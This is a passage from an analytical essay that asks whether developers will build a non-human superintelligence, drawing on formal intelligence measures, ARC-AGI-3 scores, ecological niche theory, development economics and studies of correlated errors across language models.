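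Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun in December 2025, after LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all than that they play it imperfectly.

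Goldfeder and colleagues respond that even if this is so, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are largely talking about different things. Generality in Hassabis's theoretical sense doesn't determine which of two minds is smarter, because a cheap phone with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything that a supercomputer can. Being smarter depends on what a mind achieves within its limits. By that measure, LeCun's examples support the superiority premise more than they weaken it, because if people are bad at chess, they may be bad at much else that is worth doing. Hassabis's example shows how much a rival would have to match, since inventing chess and developing the science behind an airliner take much more than a narrow skill.

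### A measure that covers every environment

Legg and Hutter tried to remove the arbitrary choice of weights. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and this repeats. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

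Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. It has nothing to do with the number.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world.
- The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour, including the probabilities of any chance events, a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
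- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on a fixed choice of computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

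An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess takes many bits to describe and the program can do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards gets a higher one. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because the environments have unequal weights. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more credence to the simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the length of the shortest description for every environment. Legg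 and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might come close to a person's score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. A deeper difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, which determines the language the program is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess very simple. Switching between two reference machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, so mathematicians can ignore the choice for many purposes. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a shift of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted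 that the choice could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how large the effect can be. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever after the agent first breaks it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it outweighs nearly all the others. An agent that follows the rule then gets almost the highest possible score, even if the rule is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter also push AIXI's score almost to zero by giving nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first and rewards every other choice. They conclude that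 the measure is "entirely subjective". They regard these reference machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones, and they describe one serious attempt as unsuccessful.

They also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, however those environments are weighted. Suppose two agents behave differently in some situation. One computable environment leads them into that situation, then gives the full reward forever for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the reverse. So if "every way" in this section's title covers every possible environment, the answer is no.

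But the same result applies to a great scientist and an agent that does nothing, and nobody would deny that the scientist is smarter. The environments in the proof reward arbitrary behaviour, and no one cares about doing well in them. One mind can be smarter than another in every way that matters to somebody, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires. This standard isn't neutral, however, because, as Togelius observes, people have built a world that fits their own abilities, so a machine competes with them largely on tasks they chose.

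### An uneven profile that is filling in

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives some indication of whether machines are becoming more like B. Its puzzles come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI system at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Such a low score on something people find easy is similar to machine A's profile.

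The gap then narrowed quickly. According to the foundation's results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Both the puzzle display and the model's moves are handled by software called a harness, and the 62.7% comes from the standard one, which is the same for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing models, but the difference suggests that much of the remaining weakness lay in keeping track of a long game.

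In the example's terms, a score of 2 has been moving towards 5. Togelius could reply that this has happened many times before. In his history of AI, researchers choose something people do well, build a machine that does it differently, find that the machine still lacks much of what people have, and choose something else. ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of ability, and its designers built it around a known weakness, so a high score doesn't rule out other weaknesses. AI systems still lack lasting memory. Robots are still clumsy, and Togelius says they struggle with door handles, though Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance and a superintelligence might not need hands.

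The history supports the superiority premise if machines' weaknesses keep disappearing once developers work on them, because people's remaining advantages would be the ones developers had not yet tried to remove. It supports Kelly if some weakness persists despite years of effort, or if machines lose one ability whenever they gain another, as his trade-off implies. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is evidence that this weakness was not permanent.

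## What an unfilled niche is, and when one gets filled

The filling premise is that developers build what fills a paying niche. Both the word "niche" and the idea that an empty one soon gets filled come from ecology. The zoologist Joseph Grinnell wrote in 1924 that when a niche falls vacant "nature hastens to supply an occupant". Ecologists still disagree about whether this happens, and even about whether a niche can exist with nothing living in it.

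### The niche in ecology

According to the philosopher James Justus's *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche* (2019), Grinnell thought of a niche as a part of the environment. The California thrasher, for example, lives in dense scrub that hides its drab plumage and allows only short flights, which suit its small wings. Charles Elton, an English ecologist, used the word to mean an animal's role in its community, mainly what it eats and what eats it. He wanted ecologists to say "there goes a badger" as they might say "there goes the vicar". Both kinds of niche can be empty.

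The most influential definition, from Hutchinson's *Concluding Remarks* (1957), is geometrical. It gives each condition that affects a species its own axis. Suppose a water animal can survive and breed at temperatures from 5 to 25 degrees and at depths from 0 to 10 metres, and neither condition affects its tolerance of the other. On those two axes its niche is a rectangle. A third condition makes it a box, and all *n* relevant conditions together make it an *n*-dimensional region. This region, which Hutchinson called the fundamental niche, contains every combination of conditions in which the species could persist indefinitely. Competitors may keep the species out of part of the region, and the part it still occupies is its realised niche.

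Hutchinson used these terms to restate what ecologists call competitive exclusion: species that live together do not have overlapping realised niches. The best-known evidence came from the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who in 1934 described growing two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, together under constant conditions. One species always drove the other to extinction. Gause explained the result with a pair of equations:

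d*N*₁/d*t* = *b*₁*N*₁ × (*K*₁ − *N*₁ − α*N*₂) / *K*₁

d*N*₂/d*t* = *b*₂*N*₂ × (*K*₂ − *N*₂ − β*N*₁) / *K*₂

- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of each species, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change.
- *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the rates at which each species would multiply if it had unlimited room.
- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the largest populations that each species could sustain alone.
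- α is the amount of species 1's room that one individual of species 2 takes up, and β is the reverse. They are 0 if the species don't affect each other and close to 1 if they live in the same way.

Suppose *K*₁ is 1,000 and *K*₂ is 800. If α and β are both 1, whether each species grows depends only on the total population. Once the total is between 800 and 1,000, species 1 keeps growing while species 2 shrinks until it dies out. Species 2 can survive only if its needs differ enough from those of species 1. If α and β are both 0.5, the populations settle at 800 and 400, and if both are 0, they settle at 1,000 and 800.

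A developer might see the same advantage in a machine that doesn't think as people do. But Gause's equations describe two species that are already present, and they don't imply that there will be a species for every possible way of living. Gause did write of "vacant places", but Justus shows that he meant only how many more individuals a population could add. Justus thinks the idea of a niche contributed very little to Gause's explanation.

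Competition can even keep niches empty. *Competing species leave many potential niches unfilled* (*Nature Ecology & Evolution*, 2017) models this by distinguishing resources that can replace each other from resources that can't. Seeds of different sizes can replace each other, so birds can divide them up finely and fill all the available niches. But even a bird with its own kind of seed must compete for nest sites, which seeds can't replace. In the model, this extra competition leaves most potential niches empty, and which ones fill may be partly arbitrary. Similarly, developers of unusual minds compete with every other developer for chips, electricity, engineers and investors' money, even if their product has no rival.

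### Can a niche be empty?

Strictly speaking, Hutchinson's definition makes an empty niche impossible, because the edges of the region are the limits of a particular species and don't exist without it. Justus points out that Hutchinson sometimes missed this consequence. In the same 1957 paper, Hutchinson wondered whether there are "really empty niches", after noticing that intensive collecting high in the Nilghiri Hills of southern India had found only three species from a group of water bugs that might have 15 or 20 in Europe. Either the three species used everything available, or there was room for more. He suspected that both were partly true but said he had no information to judge by.

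In *Adaptation* (1978), the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the objection more general. He argued that there are infinitely many ways to divide an uninhabited world into niches, so it is easy to describe an empty one. No animal lays eggs, crawls along the ground, eats grass and lives for several years, so we might say that there is an unfilled niche for grass-eating snakes. Anyone can invent more empty niches by adding an arbitrary detail to a real animal's way of life. Lewontin concluded that the concept of a niche explains and predicts nothing unless there is a natural way to divide up the world. He also argued that organisms help to make their own niches. Dry grass matters to a phoebe, a small American bird, only because phoebes build nests with it.

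Lewontin conceded that this account is incomplete. Animals moved from water to land and from land into the air, and he accepted that some ways of making a living had existed before any organism used them. But he thought nobody could predict such changes without first describing the niches from physical principles, which is difficult. The probes that looked for life on Mars offered the soil a nutrient broth suited to microbes from Earth, so they could detect only organisms that lived as those microbes do.

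Ecologists who defend the idea usually define a vacant niche as resources that nothing uses but something could. *Vacant niches in nature, ecology, and evolutionary theory* (Lekevičius, 2009) reviews their evidence, much of which comes from comparing places. The fern bracken grows in both Britain and the south-western United States. In Britain, different insects chew it, suck its sap, tunnel into it or make it grow galls, but John Lawton found no gall-makers on the American plants. The British gall-makers are evidence that the American plants offer a niche that such insects could fill. Introduced species provide similar evidence. Daniel Simberloff collected 854 cases in which people had successfully introduced a species to a new place. In 678 of them the newcomer had no effect on the species already there, and in only three did it displace a competitor. Many of the newcomers had apparently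 found unused resources.

Other estimates depend on stronger assumptions. Klaus Rohde found that marine fish of similar size and habitat had between 0 and 30 species of parasite on their gills. Assuming that every fish could support 30, he estimated that parasites fill at most 16% of these niches. But some fish may be poorer hosts for reasons that he didn't measure.

A classification by Bambach, Bush and Erwin comes closer to the principled division that Lewontin wanted. They sorted sea animals by where they live relative to the sea floor, how they move and how they feed. Six categories for each give 216 possible ways of life, of which living animals use only 92. Bambach and his co-authors suggest that many of the other 124 are impossible or too inefficient to support an animal. Lekevičius notes that an empty square in such a table may be a niche that nothing has filled yet, one that nothing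 can fill, or one whose occupant nobody has described.

The bracken and the introduced species are the strongest evidence because something already lives that way elsewhere. A non-human superintelligence has no such precedent, so its supposed niche is more like one of the 124 empty squares, and we can't tell from its being empty whether anything could fill it.

### Niches in the economy

The economist W. Brian Arthur uses the term "opportunity niches" for the openings that new technology can fill. Some are human needs, such as faster travel, and others are needs that technologies create. The car created openings for petrol stations, paved roads and mechanics. In the Santa Fe Institute's *The Nature of Technology*, a summary of his 2009 book of that name, Arthur describes invention as combining existing technologies to solve a problem. Each invention creates new problems to solve and may become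 a part of later inventions.

*Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web* (2019) describes the economy as "sucked into" opportunities it has created. On Kevin Kelly's website, *Opportunities Before Efficiencies* makes the same point with air travel. Once people could fly, they wanted to eat and watch television while flying, and then to choose what they watched. But in *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur says that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose and that one only occasionally becomes a building block for others. An unusual AI system might therefore do its own job well without leading to a more general system.

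Lewontin's objections also apply to the economy, but his demand for a natural way to divide the world into niches is easier to meet there, because buyers do the dividing. A description of work that nobody does identifies a real opportunity, rather than an arbitrary invention, if people would pay for the work. This test shows a weakness in the niche-filling argument, because customers pay for results. If they want a new drug, the opening is for anything that can find it. Calling it an opening for a mind unlike ours adds a detail that the customers didn't ask for, much as Lewontin added grass-eating to his description of a snake. The detail is justified only if nothing else could do the work.

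Developers also differ from evolution in having foresight, which affects how reliably niches fill. Natural selection keeps variants that do well now, so a species usually reaches a new way of life by small steps, each of which has to be good enough to survive. Developers can pursue a distant goal and lose money for years to reach it. They can therefore fill some niches that evolution would never reach, but they can also foresee that a project won't be profitable and decide against it.

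No one has to approve a mutation, but a developer who needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors. A niche may therefore stay empty because no investor believes in it, and investors may also fund a fashionable idea that has no niche to fill.

Developers can also create demand, because people often don't know they want something until they see it. A survey of current wants could therefore miss the most valuable uses of an unfamiliar mind. This helps the niche-filling argument by making more niches possible, but it also makes it harder to test the premise that developers will fill them. We can explain any product's success by saying it filled or created a niche, and any failure by saying the niche wasn't there. To avoid this circularity, we need to say in advance what would make a developer build something.

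### Gause's law applied to AI and people

The chemist Ugo Bardi, who credits Claude as a collaborator, applies ecology to AI more literally. In *The Limits to AIs*, he argues that people and AI systems are competitors in Gause's sense. He holds that exclusion requires only things that get copied with variations, some of which last longer than others, so it can happen without any AI system wanting anything. Model weights, network designs and training methods fit this description, since developers copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

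According to Bardi, AI systems have entered the niche of creatures that think in symbols, which only people had occupied since the Neanderthals disappeared. AI and people would compete for land, because people need fields for food and AI needs electricity, which he expects to come mostly from solar panels. In the extreme case, panels would cover the Earth and nothing living would survive.

He thinks a division of territory is more likely. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above the treeline it is too cold for trees and the grass survives. Deserts are good for solar panels, but cloudy or northern regions, which he puts at 30 to 40% of ice-free land, are bad for them and suit people fairly well. A panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. So he expects AI systems to move mostly into space and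 leave much of the Earth to us.

The argument is weakest where it compares AI systems to Gause's *Paramecium*. The cells multiply on their own when they have food, whereas AI systems multiply when people pay to copy and run them. AI systems are therefore more like wheat, which has replaced other plants over enormous areas because farmers choose to sow it. Bardi acknowledges that people now select AI systems, but thinks this is changing as the systems produce training data for other systems and evaluate their output. This lets AI systems influence what the next model is like, but people still decide how many data centres to build. The comparison with *Paramecium* would be much closer if AI systems controlled their own copying and energy supply.

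Gause's law also doesn't settle what will happen. It predicts extinction in the laboratory, but Bardi allows so many exceptions that it is compatible with extinction, sharing the Earth or a move into space. The outcome then depends on how much the competitors' needs overlap, which the law doesn't specify.

Bardi's picture also differs from the niche-filling argument, in which the new mind would do work that nobody does. In Gause's equations, α would be close to 1 for Bardi's AI systems and close to 0 for the imagined mind. Each could be right about a different resource, because a machine that takes nobody's job may still need electricity or land that people want.

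### When a developer builds

A developer builds a new mind when its expected value, less the value of the best substitute, exceeds the cost, and when the developer can capture enough of that value. Let *V* be what the new mind's work would be worth to customers, and *S* what they would gain from the best substitute after paying for it. The most they would pay for the new mind is then *V* − *S*. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, *k* the share of *V* − *S* that the developer can collect, and *C* the expected cost of developing and running the machine. The condition has two parts:

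*p* × (*V* − *S*) > *C*

*k* × *p* × (*V* − *S*) > *C*

The second inequality is stricter because *k* is at most 1, but checking them separately is useful. If the first fails, the new mind isn't worth its cost even to a developer who could collect everything customers would pay. If only the second fails, the mind would be worth building, but no one would profit from doing so.

Suppose the work would be worth $10 billion, the best substitute would give customers $4 billion in value, the chance of success is one in four and the cost is $1 billion. The expected gain is a quarter of $6 billion, or $1.5 billion, so the first inequality holds. If the developer can collect only half of the gain, it expects $750 million and shouldn't build, because it needs more than two-thirds to cover the cost. If the substitute improves until it gives customers $7 billion, the expected gain falls to $750 million,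 which is less than the cost even if the developer collects all of it.

Developers must estimate these quantities, so an optimistic one may build at a loss and a pessimistic one may miss an opportunity. A developer may also accept a loss on one machine because it expects to use what it learns to build the next. The condition describes what a well-informed developer would do for money, which is what the filling premise assumes.

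A real gap can stay empty because it has no buyer. *V* measures what people can pay, which may be much less than what they need. A drug for a disease that affects only very poor people may save many lives and still lose money. Governments and charities sometimes pay for such things, but then the niche fills because of a political or moral decision, not profit. A niche for a strange new kind of mind could stay empty for the same reason if the mind's discoveries mattered mostly to mathematicians, or to people not yet born.

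Other gaps have buyers, but a developer who fills one can't capture the value. Nobody can patent a theorem, for example, and anyone can use it once it is published. Competitors can also study a successful machine and sell a cheaper imitation. A developer can protect itself to some extent by keeping the machine on its own computers and selling only the answers. This works best for answers that lose value quickly or that customers want to keep secret, and worst for general knowledge.

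The last obstacle is the lack of a known method. Millions of people would pay for a cure for the common cold, and its inventor could patent it, but nobody has found one. In the formula, *p* is close to zero, so raising *V* doesn't help much. More money can fund research that may eventually raise *p*, but only if a method exists. Such a niche is the economic counterpart of the empty squares in the table of sea animals.

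The premise that developers will fill an empty niche is therefore reasonable as a tendency when people will pay for a product, developers can collect the money, and a method for making it is known. It is much less certain for a mind that nobody knows how to make.

### What developers say they want

Developers' announced aims are some evidence of which niches they see. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Vallor's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People already do most economically valuable work, so by this definition OpenAI is aiming at an occupied niche, where customers spend enormous sums and a better or cheaper worker could take some of that spending. The definition supports the superiority premise, since the systems must outperform people, but it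 gives OpenAI no reason to seek systems that think differently from people.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to OpenAI's definition because it excludes intelligent activities that have no market price, such as playing with a child. She contrasts it with IBM's description of strong AI as a self-aware mind equal to a human one. Developers would have had to reproduce the human mind to meet that older goal, whereas OpenAI's definition allows any mechanism that does the work well enough. Vallor sees this change as a loss, but it makes a non-human mind more likely.

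Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. "Humanist" refers to the machine's purpose and limits, and a machine could meet both requirements while working nothing like a human mind. So Microsoft is no clearer an example than OpenAI of a developer that wants difference for its own sake.

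LawZero comes closest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded this non-profit in 2025 to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a "non-agentic" system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. What people want affects how they think, so a mind that only worked out what was true would be unlike ours in an important respect. But Bengio wants this difference for safety, and LawZero doesn't need to make a profit. If it succeeded, a non-human mind would exist because donors were worried about other developers' machines, and the filling premise would not explain it.

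Writers such as Kelly and Togelius make the clearest calls to build minds because they differ from ours. Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence partly shares that aim. OpenAI has become more cautious about building AI that surpasses people at all, as its proposal to limit superintelligence shows.

The leading companies mostly don't describe their goal as filling an empty niche, but they could fill one by accident. A developer who wants a cheaper programmer or mathematician and rewards only correct results may get a machine that finds them in ways no person would, and that machine may then turn out to do work no person could. This route to a non-human mind is more plausible than deliberately trying to build one, because it starts with existing customers. It also gives developers a reason to stop once the machine is as different from people as those customers find useful.

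## Whether unlike thinking is worth more than additional human thinking

The value premise requires the worth of an unlike mind's work, *V*, to be much larger than what customers gain from the best substitute, *S*. The most obvious substitute is more human thinking, from people or from machines that copy them.

A copy of an ordinary human mind would probably add little. Employers can already hire many people cheaply, and few of us believe that ten times as many people would make ten times as many discoveries.

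This is truer of some work than of other work. A second nurse can look after a second patient, however alike the two nurses are, so their labour adds up. Judgements add up much less, because people who think alike make the same mistakes. The sociologist James Evans, in *The Case For Alien AI*, a talk at TEDxChicago, recalls the statistician Francis Galton's report of 1907 that the average guess of a crowd at a country fair came within a pound of the weight of an ox. The crowd did well because its members erred in different directions. Suppose that each person's errors average zero over many questions, that the average squared error is 1, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If *N* people average their guesses, the squared error falls to

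ρ + (1 − ρ) / *N*

With ρ at 0.2, ten people reduce the error to 0.28 and a hundred reduce it to 0.208. No number of people can reduce it below 0.2, so adding the rest of humanity to the first hundred barely helps. Adding one machine that is no more accurate than a single person, but whose errors are unrelated to ours, reduces the combined error to about 0.17 with sensible weights. Even a machine with four times a person's squared error would reduce it to 0.19. On questions like these, adding one such machine reduces the error more than adding billions of people.

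The calculation assumes that the extra human-like minds are average. A machine that thought like an outstanding cancer researcher, worked day and night and cost little to copy would be very valuable, because such researchers are scarce. So the value premise holds only if there is work that the best human thinking could not do even if it were cheap and plentiful.

### Looking where scientists don't

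Kelly (2017), in *Why we need to create AI that thinks in ways that we can't even imagine*, suggests that we will probably need other kinds of intelligence to explain quantum gravity and dark matter, and that some later problems may need hundreds of kinds. This is a guess. His example of un-human thinking that already exists is Google's photo service, which could instantly find every picture containing a bicycle among the 130,000 photographs he had uploaded. That is a remarkable memory, but a patient person could have found the same pictures.

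Evans has tried to measure the value of unlike thinking. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, asked whether machines that mimic human capacity are the best investment when tens of millions of scientists and engineers are already at work. In his talk, Evans says his team's model predicted more than 90% of the new combinations of ideas in fields from biology to physics. It missed the most important ones, which tended to come from people who had brought ideas from one field into a distant one.

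Sourati and Evans (2023) tested this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*. They linked published papers to their authors and to the materials and properties the papers mention. A program then took random walks through the links, for example from a property to a paper about it, to one of that paper's authors, to another paper by the same author, and to a material discussed there. The walks seldom connect a property with a material when no scientist knows both literatures, so they roughly imitate what scientists are likely to think of.

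The program predicted human discoveries well. Given only papers from before 2001, it chose 50 materials out of about 100,000 candidates for each of three energy-related properties, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity. Its choices matched later discoveries about twice as often as the choices of an earlier method that learned only from the text of the papers. The team also used the program to suggest drugs that might work against COVID-19. Within a year, researchers had begun clinical trials of 36 to 38% of its suggestions, compared with 10% of the text-only method's.

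Sourati and Evans then made the program avoid ideas that scientists were likely to have. They scored each material for plausibility, using the text of the literature, and for its distance from the scientists who study the property. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, controlled how much weight each score received. At −1 the program looked only for ideas close to existing experts, at 0 it considered only plausibility, and at 1 it looked only for ideas that experts were least likely to have.

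As β rose, scientists published fewer of the suggestions, and for most properties they took longer to reach the ones they did publish. To judge the unpublished suggestions, the team used physical theory and databases of protein interactions, which covered about 45% of the properties. By these measures, the average quality of the suggestions rose above that of scientists' published discoveries and stayed high until β reached about 0.4. The most promising values of β were between 0.2 and 0.3.

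These results suggest that scientists crowd together and leave good ideas nearby unexplored. But the quality scores came from theoretical models, and laboratory tests might have been less favorable. The best settings also departed only mildly from what most scientists do, as expected, since at β = 1 the program did not account for whether an idea made sense.

The program's ideas were unfamiliar, but people could have used its method to reach them. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), which builds on this work, calls such a system a "cultural alien", meaning that scientists would not have thought of its hypotheses but can understand them. A "cognitive alien" would make predictions that no scientist could understand. The evidence here supports only the cultural kind, and a person can do the same work. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one literature linked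 Raynaud's disorder, a circulatory condition, to blood thickness, while another reported that fish oil thins blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported several of his hypotheses. A well-read machine that thought exactly like Swanson could fill much of this gap.

### What players learned from machines

Board games offer better evidence about unfamiliar methods, because programs that learn by self-play owe little to human ideas. They also have a long record of human play that predates these programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a superhuman program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own.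 The researchers scored the quality of the human move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move as good as KataGo's scored 100. They measured novelty by how early a game departed from all previously recorded games.

The quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years. It then rose sharply after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and 2017, when other superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves also began to appear earlier in games. Before these programs, a novel move was on average about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.6 points and novel moves by 1.1, so the gap nearly closed.

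Players' improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of them, the rest still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has recorded before. When the team counted 600,000 moves from games between machines as already played, the rise in human novelty hardly changed. The study had no comparison group of professionals who had never seen the programs, so other changes around 2016 could account for part of the rise.

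The flat line before 2016 is probably the best evidence that additional human thinking can run into diminishing returns. Generations of professionals devoted their lives to Go and got only slightly better by this measure, then learned what they had missed from a different kind of player. It is less clear that the machine's owner could have charged much for this, because anyone could study the published games, and people who had absorbed the ideas played better than before without using the machine.

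In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns behind its chess plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from the network's internal representation of human games and if another program could learn it from examples. They then gave positions illustrating each pattern as puzzles to four grandmasters, all among the world's best players. The grandmasters attempted one set, saw AlphaZero's analysis of it, and then attempted a new set based on the same ideas.

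| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The four grandmasters together went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24, with only 12 puzzles in each set, or 16 for the fourth player. That is a small sample, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters' comments are still informative. They called some of the moves clever and others "not natural". In one line AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces and kept developing its other pieces, whereas a human player would sacrifice a queen only for something more immediate. One grandmaster failed to learn an idea about valuing space above material and rejected AlphaZero's move in the second test. Schut and colleagues suggest that people come to a position with fixed views about which principles matter, such as getting the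 king to safety early, and that AlphaZero doesn't.

Unlike thinking can find valuable things that a great deal of human thinking missed, at least in games with exact rules and a clear winner. Strong players could also learn much of what the machine found. This reduces the machine's lasting advantage but makes it easier to sell, since customers are more likely to pay for ideas they can eventually follow.

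### Whether present models differ from each other

If a new mind is valuable because it makes different errors, it matters how much the errors of today's language models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

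Voting among models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the squared error, while averaging three people's forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 would remove more than half. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human range comes from other research, and a surprising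 event makes every forecaster miss in the same direction.

The evidence about creative work is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Responses from different models were on average 71 to 82% similar, according to a program that turns each text into numbers representing its meaning. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar. In their test, answers expressing different ideas typically scored 70 to 72%. Some similarity beyond this baseline remained, and 80% of the metaphors about time from their own models included the river, but neither team collected human answers for comparison.

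These results suggest that a second or third language model adds little to the first, just as another person with the same education adds little to a committee. They don't measure how much the models differ from humans, since models very unlike us could also agree with one another. A developer whose model was equally capable but made different mistakes would have something worth selling, and the similarity of existing models leaves that gap in the market open. That similarity also suggests that competition alone has not yet pushed developers to fill the gap.

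### Buyers who want more of the same

Customers may prefer a machine that copies human thinking. Labour income is about half of the world's income, so a machine that did even a few per cent of existing work could earn trillions of dollars a year. Employers already know what that work is, what it costs and how to tell whether it has gone well, but they don't know these things about work that nobody does.

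In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson asks us to imagine that an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece. People would have had plenty of clay pots and tunics, and much more leisure, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing new things, and he concludes that machines that extend what people can do will create more value in the long run than machines that replace them. The trap is that researchers, managers and governments all have reasons to prefer replacement. Matching a person gives researchers a clear target, managers find it easier to fill an existing job than to redesign the business around a new ability, and American tax law favours spending on machines over wages.

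Evans similarly worries that human-like AI "places a bullseye on human capacity". Both want unlike machines for the sake of society. If they are right, the value premise is true in the sense that such machines would do the most good. But Brynjolfsson's essay also weakens the link between that premise and the filling premise, because the benefit of a new ability spreads across the economy while the savings from replacing a worker go to the employer. So in the condition for building, the unlike machine has the larger *V*, but the copy may have the larger *k*.

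It is also hard to establish how much an unlike mind is worth. Suppose that a right answer is worth $10 million, that acting on a wrong one costs $20 million, and that the machine is right 60% of the time. Someone who always follows its advice without checking it expects to lose $2 million, because the expected gain is $6 million and the expected loss is $8 million. If a $1 million test can tell right answers from wrong ones, the same machine is worth $5 million. Without the test, the machine is worth using only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, and the customer needs some way of knowing that it is.

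Kelly acknowledges the difficulty, noting that some mathematicians don't accept proofs that only a computer can check. But people often rely on results they can't explain. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, because patients slept and then woke up. People can come to trust a strange mind in the same way when its answers are quick to test, as a new material or a chess move is. Trust is much harder to establish for advice on, say, how to run a country's pension system, because by the time the result is known, nobody can go back and try the alternative. This weakens the niche-filling argument, because fields with quick tests are also the ones in which developers can most easily train a narrow tool.

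### Teams, tools and services

A person working with an uneven machine is another substitute, as the example of machine A showed, provided that each does what they do best. Experiments show that this is hard to arrange. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

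| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
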